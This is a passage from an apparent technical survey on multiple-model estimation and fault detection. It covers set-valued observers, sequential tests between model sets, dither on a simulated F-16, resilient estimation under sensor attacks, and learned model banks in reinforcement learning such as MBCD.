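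Rosa and Silvestre give each observer a range of parameter values instead of a single value, so there are no gaps between candidates. Each range has its own controller, and the supervisor stops using a controller once its observer's set is empty. If the true parameter stays in one of the ranges and the limits are correct, the observer for that range never has an empty set, so the correct range is never rejected, however long the system runs. This is a stronger guarantee than a martingale test gives.

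The weakness is that a wrong model may never be rejected. If a thin film of oil lets the cart cover 3 cm of every 4, the dry-floor model can account for this with a disturbance of −1 cm in every cycle, and the oily model with +1 cm. Both disturbances are within the limit, so neither set is ever empty. A statistical test counts a disturbance that always points the same way as evidence against a model. With the cart's usual filter settings, the mean test would have an even chance of detecting the film after about eight cycles.

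*Multiple-Model Adaptive Control of Uncertain LPV Systems* (Rosa, 2011), the doctoral thesis behind the method, calculates how many measurements guarantee that only the correct range remains. One example is a simulated robot arm with an elastic joint whose stiffness lies in one of three ranges. For three stiffness values well inside their ranges, the theory guaranteed a decision within 48, 43 and 75 measurements. In ten simulated runs for each value, the decision took about 7, 12 and 13 measurements on average. The guarantee does not hold near the boundary between two ranges, and in general it also requires disturbances strong enough to make the models behave differently.

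### When the bounds are wrong

Rosa and Silvestre warn that the guarantee against false rejection depends on the assumed limits, and that the correct model may be refuted if disturbances exceed them. Gaussian noise has no limit. With a limit of four standard deviations, about one value in 16,000 will exceed it, although a single such value doesn't always empty the set. Rosa and Silvestre clipped the random noise in their simulations.

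For a plant that changes over time, Rosa adds a global observer. It covers the whole range of parameter values, allows them to change at any rate, and assumes a much higher limit on disturbances (30 newtons in one simulation, compared with 3 for the other observers). This makes its set much larger, so it should never be empty. If all the other observers have empty sets, every candidate range has been rejected. The supervisor then restarts those observers from the global observer's set, because the parameters may have moved into a range that was ruled out earlier.

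In this scheme, such a verdict means either that the parameter has moved from one range to another or that the assumed limit on disturbances is too low. Rosa uses timing to tell these apart, assuming that the parameter stays in each range for at least some minimum period. If all the sets become empty twice within that period, movement can't be the reason, so the supervisor raises the limit.

This leaves out a third explanation, that the plant has a structure none of the models share. If the cart is on a slope and rolls back 3 cm per cycle, both floor models may fail repeatedly. The supervisor would keep raising the limit until 3 cm counted as an ordinary disturbance and the rejections stopped. This is the same mistake as inflating a Kalman filter's noise variance to silence an alarm. The scheme Rosa describes also never lowers the limit, and the thesis lists lowering it as future work. For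 an agent in an open environment, a raised limit should therefore itself count as an alarm.

Rosa and Silvestre compared their set-valued method with a bank of Kalman filters on a simulated pair of masses joined by a spring. The spring's stiffness varied slowly between 0.25 and 1.75 newtons per metre, across four ranges, while the strength of the disturbances also varied. Once the disturbances were more than three times their nominal strength, the Kalman bank switched among the four controllers at every sampling time. The set-valued method eventually chose the right controller, though with some large swings in the output when it switched. However, it also had a rule for raising its assumed disturbances, and Rosa and Silvestre describe no such rule for the Kalman bank. That rule may explain the result as much as the use of sets does.

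With disturbances at their nominal strength, the Kalman bank was usually faster. In one of Rosa's tests, both systems had to use a wrong controller for a tenth of a second. With the softest spring, the set-valued method took nearly 14 seconds to return to the right controller and did much worse than the Kalman bank, but with the stiffest spring it needed only one measurement and did better. Rosa then added a check on whether the output was larger than the chosen controller should ever allow, which reduced the 14 seconds to less than 8. This check tests absolute fit using the results of control, and it works only if the system has settled and the strength of the disturbances is known.

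The method also needs a lot of computation. With several state variables, the set of possible states is a many-sided solid that the computer stores as a list of inequalities. The list can grow at every step, and pruning it requires solving small optimization problems before the next measurement arrives. If the model's parameters are uncertain, the exact set may not be convex, so the observer has to use a larger, simpler set that contains it. Rounding errors can exclude the true state, and enlarging the set a little to prevent this makes wrong models harder to refute. Ellipsoids need less computation but may be far too large. Rosa concludes that the computation can be prohibitive for plants with many states. The method is therefore probably impractical for most agents that work from camera images.

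### Testing one set of models against another

An engineer may only need to know which group of models to run. A tracker, for example, has to decide whether an aircraft has started to manoeuvre, regardless of the type of manoeuvre. Li (2000), in *Multiple-model estimation with variable structure. II. Model-set adaptation*, treats such decisions as sequential tests between possibly overlapping sets of models.

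The test needs a likelihood for a whole set. If $M$ is a set of candidates, its likelihood for the new observation is

$$L_M(y_t) = \sum_{k\in M} f_k(y_t)\,p_k(t-1),$$

where the weights $p_k$ add up to one within the set. This is the denominator of Bayes' rule. For two sets $M_0$ and $M_1$, the test multiplies the ratios $L_{M_1}/L_{M_0}$ together over time. It chooses $M_1$ when the product reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, chooses $M_0$ when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise waits for another observation. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of wrongly choosing $M_1$ and $\beta$ that of wrongly choosing $M_0$. If both are 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. This is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, with sets in place of single models.

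*Multiple-Model Hypothesis Testing Using Adaptive Representative Model* (Liu, Lan and Li) describes a problem that arises when the true model is in neither set. Within each set, the weight moves to the candidate closest to the true model, so the set's likelihood eventually becomes that candidate's likelihood. But designers usually intend a set to represent the whole region between its members, and the closest member may represent that region badly.

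Suppose that $M_0$ contains $\theta=0$ and $\theta=4$ and represents every value from 0 to 4, while $M_1$ contains 3 and 5 and represents every value from 3 to 5. If the true $\theta$ is 2.2, it lies only in the region of $M_0$, but the closest member of $M_0$ is 1.8 away and the closest member of $M_1$ is 0.8 away. The log of the ratio therefore grows by about 1.3 per reading in favour of $M_1$, and the test picks the wrong region after about four readings.

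Liu and colleagues replace each set with a representative model, which can be any model in the region and changes as data arrive. In the version for models that differ only in their parameters, the representative's parameters are the average of the members' values, weighted by model probability. With equal weights, the representative of $M_0$ would have $\theta=2$. It gains 0.30 per reading even against $\theta=3$, the best value in the other region, so the test chooses $M_0$ after about 15 readings.

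Some models, such as one for steady turning and one for steady acceleration, can't be averaged. For these, Liu and colleagues choose from the models in the region the one whose prediction has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The truth is unknown, so they use the bank's combined prediction instead. The weakness is that the combined prediction contains any error shared by all the models in the bank.

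They tested both versions on simulated aircraft tracking, with 1,000 runs per setting and permitted error rates of 1%. In one test, $M_0$ held two negative accelerations and $M_1$ two positive ones, and the true acceleration ranged from slightly below the lowest of these to slightly above the highest. The other test used models with different structures. The representative models needed fewer measurements on average than the set likelihoods did, and the set closer to the truth was more likely to be chosen. The difference in measurements was small in absolute terms, because even the slower methods averaged fewer than 12 in the first test and 19 in the second.

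When the true acceleration was zero, halfway between the two sets, the test still had to end by choosing one of them. Testing sets against each other therefore has the same limitation as weighting single candidates, because the result only shows which set is better. The test can reject every candidate in the current bank only if the other set stands for "anything else", which again requires a catch-all and a decision about how wide to make it.

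### Moving the bank

Once an agent has rejected all its candidate models, it needs others. If the engineer has prepared more models than the computer can run at once, the filter bank can move among them. In *Moving-Bank Multiple Model Adaptive Algorithms Applied to Flexible Spacecraft Control*, Filios (1985) simulated a spacecraft with a rigid hub and four flexible arms. The density and stiffness of the arms were uncertain, and ten possible values of each gave a grid of 100 models. Filios ran only nine filters at a time, in a three-by-three block that could slide across the grid.

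One rule for moving the block used absolute fit. If the normalized squared residuals of all nine filters exceeded a threshold, the block moved towards the filter with the smallest residual. This rule reacts quickly, but one bad measurement can trigger it. Another rule used only the weights and centred the block on the most probable filter. New filters started from the bank's current state estimate and shared the probability of the filters they replaced. Filios found that dividing this probability equally worked as well as calculating a separate share for each new filter.

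The block could also change its spacing. Its filters started four grid points apart, to cover most of the grid, and moved closer together as the parameter estimate became more certain. The plan was to spread them out again if the parameters suddenly jumped, but this failed because the residuals responded more to ordinary noise than to the jump, and Filios could not find a threshold that separated the two. The block therefore had to follow jumps by sliding alone.

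The failure did little harm in this case. The spacecraft had ten accurate sensors, and a filter with the wrong density and stiffness estimated its motion as well as a filter with the right ones. Filios concluded that this spacecraft probably didn't need an adaptive estimator. The parameters had little effect on the predictions, so they were hard to identify and errors in them hardly mattered. They may matter more for a movement that the agent hasn't yet tried.

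### Adding a model, and when more models hurt

A moving bank can only use models on its predefined grid. In *Expected-Mode Augmentation Algorithms for Variable-Structure Multiple-Model Estimation*, Li, Jilkov and colleagues add a candidate whose parameter is the probability-weighted average of the existing candidates' parameters, recalculated at every step. If the true $\theta$ is 1.5 and the weight is split evenly between candidates at 1 and 2, the new candidate matches it exactly.

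They tested this on a simulated aircraft that could accelerate in any horizontal direction at up to about 4g. Seven fixed models plus one or two averaged ones tracked it more accurately than thirteen fixed models, using 50 to 67% as much computation. The second averaged model, which combined only the three most probable candidates, mainly reduced the peak errors after sudden manoeuvres.

But an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. If the true $\theta$ is 5 and the candidates are 0, 1 and 2, the added model can never exceed 2. Averaging the dry-floor and oily-floor models also can't produce a term for rolling downhill. The method therefore helps only when the truth lies between candidates, which is the least serious of the three ways it can lie outside the set.

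Li and Bar-Shalom (1992), in *Mode-set adaptation in multiple-model estimators for hybrid systems*, found that adding more models, even when the computer can run them, doesn't guarantee better estimates and may make them worse. They proposed changing the set of models during operation instead, which engineers call variable-structure estimation.

Adding a candidate model can do harm. Suppose, in a version of the running example, that $\theta$ can only be 1 or 2 and is currently 1. With only these two candidates, the log-odds of 1 over 2 grow by 0.5 per reading. If a designer adds $\theta=1.5$, which never occurs, the log-odds of 1 over 1.5 grow by only 0.125 per reading, so the blended estimate stays too high about four times as long.

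Li and colleagues derive a condition for when additional models help. Let $e_M$ be the mean squared error of the old set's estimate, $e_C$ that of the added models' estimate, and $\mu$ the weight that the added models receive. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, the combined error is $(1-\mu)^2e_M+\mu^2e_C$. This is smaller than $e_M$ if

$$\mu < \frac{2e_M}{e_M+e_C}.$$

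Added models that are better than the old ones always satisfy this condition. If their mean squared error is three times that of the old ones, they help only while their weight is below one half. Li and colleagues reconcile this with the 1992 finding by noting that their argument covers only added models that could be true. The argument also assumes that the enlarged set contains the true model, which an agent can't take for granted after rejecting all its candidates.

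### Building a new model

If the truth lies beyond the range of the candidates, the agent has to fit a new model to the data. In the running example, this needs only a Kalman filter that treats $\theta$ as unknown, with a starting estimate of 2 and a variance of 9. Its first prediction is the same as the catch-all's, a reading of 2 with variance 10, but it then updates its estimate with each reading. If $\theta$ is 5, its estimate after ten readings averages 4.97, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

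The learning filter also detects errors that the catch-all misses. If $\theta$ is 2.5, the catch-all never catches up with the $\theta=2$ candidate, but the learning filter does after about 17 readings on average. This advantage comes from assuming that $\theta$ is constant. If the real value alternates between 0 and 2, the learning filter settles on 1 and predicts no better than the candidate already there. A bank can reasonably include the learning filter for new values of a known parameter and the catch-all for large errors of any kind.

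Finding a new model structure is harder than finding a new parameter value. Someone has to think of the slope before they can add a term for rolling to the cart's model, unless the agent uses a flexible learned model that can represent slopes without an explicit term for them. Such a model needs more readings from the new conditions, including some held back to test it.

### Detecting a mismatch and having a safe action

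The agent still has to act while it collects those readings. Once it has rejected every model, it knows that its predictions are unreliable, but it usually needs a prediction to choose a safe action. Rosa and Silvestre's stability proof assumes that each range of parameter values has a controller that works throughout that range. If the plant's parameters are outside all the ranges, the proof doesn't guarantee that any of the controllers will work.

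Filios reports that Maybeck and Hentz met this problem when they developed the moving bank. Until the bank had found the right parameters, it often applied the wrong control and made their simulated system unstable. They had to switch the control off at the start of each run and again after every jump in the parameters. They also suggested using a fixed controller, designed for typical parameter values, instead of no control. The safer choice depends on the plant. Without control, a flexible structure in space may only vibrate for a while, but many aircraft would crash.

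Stopping the warehouse cart with a command of zero is reasonable on an oily floor, but on the slope a cart without a brake would roll back. An engineer therefore has to choose a fallback that suits the changes that might have caused the alarm, including those that no candidate describes. A mechanical brake is better than a command of zero because it doesn't depend on the model.

While the cart is stopped, the agent also gets no evidence about how it responds to commands, so the agent could remain stopped indefinitely with no way to build a better model. Filios fed a small 20-hertz test signal to the spacecraft's actuators to keep gathering information while the control was off. A cart could similarly make movements of a centimetre or two, if it has enough clearance that a wrong movement would do no harm.

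The threshold for an alarm should depend on what the agent does in response. If a cart only slows down, a false alarm wastes little time, so the test can be sensitive. If the cart stops in a busy aisle or discards a model that took weeks to train, the alarm should require stronger evidence. An engineer can set a separate threshold for each response, so that the cart slows down at the first sign of misfit and replaces its model only after the misfit has persisted.

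## Environment changes that residuals do not show

An agent can't detect oil on the floor while its cart is stopped, because the dry-floor and oily-floor models predict the same observations after a command of zero. The agent can distinguish two models only if it can take some action after which they predict different observations from its sensors.

Rosa and Silvestre, in *On the Distinguishability of Discrete Linear Time-Invariant Dynamic Systems*, give a strict version of this condition. They call two linear systems absolutely distinguishable in $N$ measurements if the two outputs must differ somewhere in those measurements, whatever the starting states, commands, disturbances and sensor errors. The only exception is the trivial case in which all of these are zero. To check the condition, an engineer lists all these unknowns in one long vector $v$ and builds a matrix $M_N$ that converts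 $v$ into the difference between the two output records. The systems are distinguishable exactly when

$$M_N v = 0 \quad\text{only for}\quad v = 0,$$

or, in the language of linear algebra, when $M_N$ has full column rank. In plain terms, no combination of circumstances can make the two systems produce the same record.

If every sensor can make errors of any size, the condition always fails, because the errors could account for any difference. Rosa and Silvestre therefore put limits on the disturbances and sensor errors, and require a minimum of excitation, or enough movement to reveal the difference between the models.

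The cart example shows why both are necessary. Suppose that disturbances stay within 1 cm per cycle and sensor errors within 2 cm. At a command of 4 cm, a cart on a dry floor moves at least 3 cm per cycle and a cart on oil moves at most 3 cm, so an unlucky run of disturbances could make the two look the same forever. The data refuted the dry-floor model on the third cycle in the earlier example only because the disturbances happened to be mild. At a command of 5 cm, the smallest dry movement is 4 cm and the largest oily one is 3.5 cm. The gap between the two positions grows by at least 0.5 cm per cycle and exceeds the combined sensor errors by the ninth cycle. At a command of 6 cm, it exceeds them by the fifth.

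Smaller faults need more excitation to be detected. In one of Rosa and Silvestre's simulations, a sensor lost either 40% or 10% of its sensitivity. With weak disturbances, their observer rejected the healthy-sensor model within six steps in all 1,000 runs for the 40% loss, but in only 6% of runs for the 10% loss. With disturbances 20 times as intense, it rejected that model within six steps in every run for both losses.

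### A cautious policy can hide its own model's error

Suppose that an action $u$ changes the observation by $b\,u$, the noise variance is 1, and the agent's value of $b$ is too high by 0.5. The residual then averages $-0.5u$. A one-sided mean test at the 1% level has an even chance of detecting this when $0.5u\sqrt n = 2.33$, so it needs

$$n \approx \frac{21.6}{u^2}$$

readings. That is about 22 readings if $u=1$ and about 2,160 if $u=0.1$. Slowing down at the first sign of trouble is often sensible, but a cart that slows to a tenth of its speed needs a hundred times as many readings to confirm the trouble.

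An agent that allows for its own uncertainty can get stuck this way. Suppose its goal is to make $b\,u$ equal 1, and its estimate of $b$ is 1 with variance $p$. The expected squared error is $(u-1)^2 + p\,u^2$ plus the noise variance, which is smallest at $u = 1/(1+p)$. If the agent is certain of $b$, it chooses $u=1$. If $p=9$, it chooses $u=0.1$, and the next reading only reduces $p$ to about 8.3. If $b$ also drifts, adding a variance of 1 per step, $p$ rises to about 9.3 and the next action is even smaller.

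Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early report of it. According to the lecture slides for DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), such a cautious controller suits plants with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not changing plants in general. One remedy is dual control, in which the designer adds a term to the controller's loss for the quality of its parameter estimates (*Adaptive dual control*, 2002). The controller will then accept a slightly worse action now if that action improves those estimates.

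### How feedback masks a fault

Feedback can hide a fault even from an agent that keeps acting. Suppose a cart with an exact position sensor has to stay at a mark on the floor despite disturbances, and in every cycle it commands a move of half the distance back to the mark. Then oil halves the effect of every command, and the floor sags so that the cart rolls a quarter of the way back by itself each cycle. The command and the rolling now each cover a quarter of the distance, so the cart still returns half the distance per cycle, as its model predicts, and the residuals do not change. But if the agent then commands a move of 10 cm away from the mark, the cart will move only 5 cm.

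Two changes will rarely cancel so neatly. More often, feedback keeps the evidence of a change weak. With the oil alone, the commands stay small because the cart stays near its mark, and the normalized squared residual averages only 1.14. A chi-square test would need more than 500 cycles for an even chance of an alarm, while comparing the residuals with the commands would take about 38 cycles.

*Active fault detection*, a summary of research on such test signals, gives the general reason for this masking. A controller usually makes the closed loop robust to faults, which makes them harder for a monitor to detect than they would be without feedback.

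Deliberate test inputs, which engineers call dither, keep the sag from hiding the effect of the oil. If the cart adds a random 1 cm forwards or backwards to each command, the oil shortens each of these extra movements by half a centimetre. The sag can't compensate for that, because the extra movements don't depend on where the cart is. A mean test on the residuals, with their signs flipped to match the dither, has a 50% chance of detecting the oil after about 22 cycles, even when the two changes would otherwise cancel.

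### Dither on a simulated F-16

The best evidence on dither comes from Maybeck and several students, who tested filter banks on simulated aircraft in the 1990s. Menke and Maybeck tested a bank on a simulated F-16. It had one candidate for a healthy aircraft and twelve for single failures, five in the actuators that move the control surfaces and seven in the sensors. In the runs they illustrate, the bank identified a complete failure within 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. They report only one misidentification in more than 2,000 runs.

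That one error is a case of poor distinguishability. The rudder had failed, but the bank diagnosed the fault as a dead yaw-rate sensor (the sensor that measures how fast the nose swings sideways). The test input was a rudder kick, which produces almost no yaw when the rudder has failed, so the sensor's reading was close to the zero expected from a dead sensor. More rudder commands would not have helped. Menke and Maybeck suggest turning the aircraft with its other control surfaces, after which only a working sensor would show a yaw rate.

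Partial failures were harder to detect. In level flight with gentle dither, the bank usually missed an actuator that had lost less than half its effect. When the loss was between 50% and 75%, the bank split the weight between the healthy and failed candidates, as its designers had hoped.

Short dither pulses worked, but a failure between two pulses went unnoticed until the next one, so Menke and Maybeck preferred continuous sine waves. A failed actuator also weakened the dither, which made a second failure harder to find. Menke and Maybeck retried four of the difficult failure pairs with stronger or differently shaped dither, and detection improved in all four. Lewis (1996), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation and Control Redistribution for the Vista F-16*, instead passed the lost part of the signal to the actuators that still worked. The bank then detected about 98% of second failures,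 most of them in under half a second. Clark (1997), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation and Control Redistribution Performance on the VISTA F-16*, extended the system to pairs of partial failures, but the results fell short of Clark's hopes.

In all these tests, the failures came from the list the designers had prepared. Menke and Maybeck's simulated aircraft was also linear, like the models in the filters. Eide and Maybeck (1996), in *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16*, used a detailed nonlinear simulation, so no candidate matched the aircraft exactly. At first the bank raised too many false alarms and missed too many failures. Eide and Maybeck removed the false alarms by raising the noise level set in the filters, which slowed some detections. This change also made the residuals of the healthy and failed candidates hard to tell apart, except in the sensor that had failed.

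Eide and Maybeck then tested the tuned system at 24 other combinations of speed and altitude. It performed acceptably only within a region of about 0.03 Mach by 3,000 feet. The problem was false alarms at both lower and higher speeds, although they had expected missed failures at low speeds, where the same dither moves the aircraft less. The bank had no model of a healthy aircraft at a different speed, so it reported failures in parts that were working. Dither can't fix this, because it makes every mismatch more visible, including those that no model in the bank represents.

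### How small can the test input be?

A pilot may object to constant shaking, so the dither has to be gentle. Hanlon measured how small the dither could be on a simulated unmanned aircraft, using three detectors. The first was a standard bank, and the second was the bank that looks for power at the dither's frequency in the residuals. The third used a single filter and tested its residuals against the pattern expected from each failure, whenever enough evidence could have built up. The table gives the average time in seconds that each detector took to identify a failed elevator, and F marks the settings at which false alarms became a problem.

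| Strength of dither | Standard bank | Residual-correlation bank | Single filter with repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.42 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 1/10 | 0.96 | 1.85 | 0.41 |
| 1/20 | 3.28 F | 1.99 | 0.82 F |
| 1/40 | over 7 F | 1.95 | 1.93 F |
| 1/100 | over 7 F | 3.43 F | over 8 F |

The residual-correlation bank is slow with strong dither because it needs 100 samples, or two seconds of data, to estimate the power at one frequency. But it still works at a fortieth of the full input, where the other two are unreliable. Its times are averages of only four runs, compared with ten for the others, so small differences in that column mean little. *Multiple-model adaptive estimation using a residual correlation Kalman filter bank* (Hanlon and Maybeck, 2000) presents the method as a way to make the dither so weak that pilots and passengers might not notice it.

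Stronger dither sometimes slowed detection. The standard bank took 2.29 seconds to identify a rudder failure with full-strength dither, but 1.04 seconds at a quarter of that strength. The failed-rudder filter's model was wrong until the rudder failed, and the strong dither had driven its state estimate so far off that it needed time to recover. (Mixing solves this problem in the interacting multiple model filter.) Hanlon also noticed that false alarms increased just before detection broke down, and suggested using their rate to set the strength of the dither.

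### What probing costs

In the example with $b\,u$, the number of readings needed is proportional to $1/u^2$. The sum of the squared test inputs up to detection is therefore about 22 whatever their size, and weaker dither only spreads the same disturbance over a longer time. Weak dither still has an advantage if small movements do no harm at all, as when they stay inside the clearance around a cart, but the agent then uses a wrong model for longer. Niemann, Stoustrup and Poulsen (2014) describe the same trade-off in *Controller modification applied for active fault detection*. Test inputs disturb the output, so engineers keep them small, and detection can then take a long time. The paper proposes modifying the feedback controller to deal with this.

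Esna Ashari, Nikoukhah and Campbell (2012), in *Effects of feedback on active fault detection*, study short test signals that disturb the system as little as possible but are certain to reveal a fault for any uncertainty within given bounds. Raimondo, Braatz and Scott, in *Active Fault Diagnosis using Moving Horizon Input Design*, revise the signal as measurements arrive, which can make it shorter or less disruptive without losing the guarantee. Šimandl, Punčochář and Herejt, in *Optimal Input and Decision in Multiple Model Fault Detection*, choose the test inputs and the fault decisions together. *Active Fault Detection in Static Systems* applies active detection to power grids with many inverters, where fault currents can be too small for ordinary protection equipment to detect.

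These guarantees need a list of possible faults and limits on the uncertainty. An agent that suspects an unlisted change has neither, and it can't rely on its model to predict what a probe will do. The size of the probe should therefore depend on the worst response the engineer considers plausible. An agent can test a payment system by sending one cent, but some actions, such as deleting a database, have no small version.

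A system can probe less often if it chooses when to probe. Menke and Maybeck point out that ordinary manoeuvres probably excite an aircraft enough to reveal a failure, and that a failure in level flight is less urgent. But a failure that goes unnoticed in level flight becomes urgent at the next sharp turn, when the pilot needs the failed part. A short test just before a risky action seems the better compromise, much as a driver tests the brakes before going down a hill.

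### Good predictions and bad decisions

Residuals don't reveal some changes, such as a move to an unfamiliar aisle where the model still predicts well, or a change in the reward. A score for how well the training data covered a state and action can flag the unfamiliar aisle, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong there. The agent has to learn of a changed reward from the reward itself or from the owner.

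Errors over long horizons are harder to handle, because the model really is wrong. Suppose the cart drifts 0.2 cm per cycle further than its model predicts. With the filter's usual gain of one half, the residual averages 0.4 cm, or a fifth of its standard deviation. This shift is within the CUSUM's slack of 0.25, so with a threshold of 16 the CUSUM takes about 570 cycles on average to raise an alarm. The delay does no harm if the cart replans in every cycle, but a forecast 400 cycles ahead, such as one used to book a loading bay, is wrong by 80 cm. The slack therefore has to suit the longest plan that relies on the model.

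Some long-run errors do not appear in the residuals until it is too late. If hard cornering slowly wears out a bearing, a model that omits wear may predict every movement correctly until the bearing breaks. Until then, only a sensor on the bearing could distinguish that model from one that includes wear.

So the size of a residual is a poor measure of how much the error matters. The relevant quantity is the decision loss, which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the agent chooses, both measured in the real plant. In the earlier example, the thermometer reads 30 degrees when every candidate predicts 20, and the normalized squared residual is 100. If no action depends on the temperature, the decision loss is zero.

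Suppose the cart has to stop 6 cm from the edge of a loading dock, and its stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the model is right, the cart goes over the edge in about 0.13% of stops. If a little oil carries it 1 cm further than predicted, the normalized squared residual averages only 1.25, but the risk of going over more than quadruples, to 0.62%. The mean test needs about 22 stops for a 50% chance of detecting the oil, and by then the cart has had a 13% chance of falling off. An engineer who knew which predictions the decision depended on would leave a wider margin at the dock and ignore the thermometer.

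There is little direct evidence on how often a monitor misses changes that harm decisions or detects changes that don't. Menke and Maybeck raised the noise variance of single sensors by factors of 2 to 10, and their bank, which had no candidate for a noisier sensor, detected these faults poorly. They add that such faults do not affect control much. In that case the monitor missed mostly faults that did little harm, but the dock example shows that a designer can't count on this.

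### Manipulated observations

All the tests so far assume that the observations come from the plant, even if a sensor is faulty. An adversary who can influence what the agent observes may be able to keep the residuals normal while the plant does something else. This too is a failure of distinguishability, because if an attacked plant and a healthy one give the agent the same observations, no calculation on those observations can separate them.

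Resilient estimators are designed to recover the true state despite an attack. *Switching and Data Injection Attacks on Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli, 2017) describes one that uses a bank of filters. Each candidate model combines a mode of operation, such as a particular layout of a power network, with a hypothesis about which sensors and actuators the adversary controls. The filters treat the false signals as unknown inputs and make no assumption about their size or pattern. Under certain conditions, the state estimates become unbiased in the long run, in some cases even if the bank never identifies the attack.

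These conditions are demanding. The adversary can control only a limited number of signals. Every mode must be strongly detectable, which roughly means that the observations eventually determine the state, whatever the unknown inputs are. Yong and colleagues note that any method would need this condition. The designer must know a linear model of each mode and the variances of its noise. The number of candidate models also grows quickly. If two of ten vulnerable signals are under attack, there are 45 possible pairs for each mode of operation.

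An engineer can do more to justify the limit on the number of attacked signals than the other assumptions, by giving a deployed agent sensors chosen so that no single intruder could reach all of them. The assumption that the models are known is weaker. If the environment has changed in a way that no candidate model describes, the estimator may classify that change as an attack, or classify a real attack as an environment change.

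## Banks of learned models in reinforcement learning

Engineers wrote the equations for the models in the banks described so far, but few deployed agents have such equations for their environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own experience to predict the effects of its actions, and uses the predictions to choose actions that earn reward. The agent can also keep several learned models and compare their prediction errors.

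### What replaces each part of the filter bank

A neural network replaces each filter's plant model and predicts the next observation from the current state and action. If the network also outputs a variance, this can serve as $S$, the predicted variance of the residual. Otherwise an engineer can estimate $S$ from the network's errors on held-out data. Errors on the training data are too small. For example, if the true noise variance is 1 but the network has partly memorized its training data and its average squared error there is 0.5, setting $S$ to 0.5 will make the normalized squared residual average at least 2 even when nothing has changed.

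Some learned filters provide no variance. The network that Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos use for filtering outputs the gain directly and keeps no covariances, so there is no predicted size to compare its residuals with.

The agent also needs a policy for each model. Reinforcement learning researchers use "context" to mean a set of conditions under which the dynamics and rewards stay the same. A learned bank typically stores one model and one policy per context.

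The classical guarantees only partly carry over. A Kalman filter's $S$ is exact if its linear model is right, but a network's variance is learned and may be badly wrong far from the training data, as on the cart's ramp.

The convergence theorem assumes fixed candidates, but learned models usually keep training. Suppose a model estimates $\theta$ by moving 5% of the way towards each new reading. If $\theta$ jumps from 2 to 5, the average residual shrinks from 3 to 0.3 within 45 readings. A slow test may miss the change, and if $\theta$ later returns to 2, the agent will no longer have a model for that value.

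Sharing data causes a different problem, because two similar networks trained on the same data tend to become the same model. The log-odds between them then wander at random, as they do for any two tied candidates.

### Responsibility signals

Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an early bank of learned models. Each module has a prediction model and a controller. A module's weight, which they call its responsibility signal, is a softmax of the prediction errors:

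$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the module's sum of squared errors, with older errors counting less. The formula is Bayes' rule for Gaussian errors, except that old evidence fades and all modules share one variance $\sigma^2$. The shared variance prevents β dominance, but it also prevents the modules from representing different noise levels.

Discounting old evidence lets the weights reverse quickly. In one task, Doya and colleagues discounted old evidence by 20% per step. With that discount in the running example, the odds of $\theta=1$ over $\theta=2$ would level off at about 12 to 1 and would reverse about four readings after a change.

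The responsibility signal weights the modules' predictions and actions, and also sets how much each prediction model and each controller learns from new data. A module that predicts slightly better under some condition therefore gets most of the training on that condition and improves further, so the modules specialize without anyone assigning them roles.

In the first test, a hunter chased prey on a 7-by-7 grid whose edges wrapped around. The prey moved diagonally, in one of four directions chosen at random for each trial. Each of four modules specialized in a different direction, and the average number of steps to a catch came close to the theoretical minimum. Another method, which chose modules by their estimates of future reward, did no better than ordinary learning without modules. Doya and colleagues suggest that these estimates hardly differ while the prey is far away, whereas a single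 movement of the prey reveals its direction.

The second test was to swing up a pendulum with a weak motor. After 50 trials with one pendulum, the four modules had formed two pairs of near-duplicates. Doya and colleagues then began alternating that pendulum with one ten times as long and a fifth as heavy. At first the modules adjusted toward both pendulums, and control of the original one got worse. After about 80 trials they had begun to specialize, and the system could swing up both pendulums.

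A learned bank can thus learn its own candidate models, but the responsibilities still sum to one, however badly all the modules predict. The way $\sigma$ is set makes this worse. In the pendulum task, Doya and colleagues moved $\sigma$ towards twice the average prediction error after every trial, which keeps competition soft while all the models are still poor. But if the environment changes in a way that no module can predict, $\sigma$ grows until the errors look ordinary, as they do when an engineer raises a filter's assumed noise. The responsibilities also depend only on predictions of the state, so a change in the reward does not affect them.

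### Creating a model when none fits

*Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced RL-CD, which addresses the case where no model in the bank fits the environment. As Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) describe it, the algorithm estimates each model's prediction quality and creates a new model when none of the existing ones performs well, so the bank doesn't need to be complete at the start. However, RL-CD works only in discrete environments, which excludes most robots.

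In *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Alegre and colleagues presented MBCD, a successor for continuous states and actions. For each context, it stores a group of five networks, the data collected in that context, and a policy. The networks predict the reward as well as the next state, so MBCD can also detect a change in the agent's goal.

MBCD runs a CUSUM for every stored model $k$, using the log-likelihood ratio between that model and the one in use:

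$$W_k \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; W_k + \log\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_{\text{current}}(y_t)}\right).$$

When a score exceeds a threshold $h$, MBCD switches to the model with the highest score. One further score, $W_{\text{new}}$, stands for a context that the agent has never met. Its likelihood is the density that the current model gives to a point $\delta$ standard deviations from its own prediction. For a single predicted quantity with standardized residual $z_t$, the ratio simplifies, and each observation adds

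$$\tfrac12\left(z_t^2 - \delta^2\right)$$

to $W_{\text{new}}$. The score therefore grows only when the normalized squared residual averages more than $\delta^2$. MBCD has a test of absolute fit built into its switching rule.

In the robot experiments, $\delta$ was 2 and $h$ was 100. Suppose a bank with candidates 0, 1 and 2 is using $\theta=1$ when the true value jumps to 5. The score for $\theta=2$ grows by 3.5 per reading, but $W_{\text{new}}$ grows by 6.5 and crosses the threshold $h$ after about 16 readings. MBCD would correctly start a new model, whereas an ordinary bank would settle on $\theta=2$.

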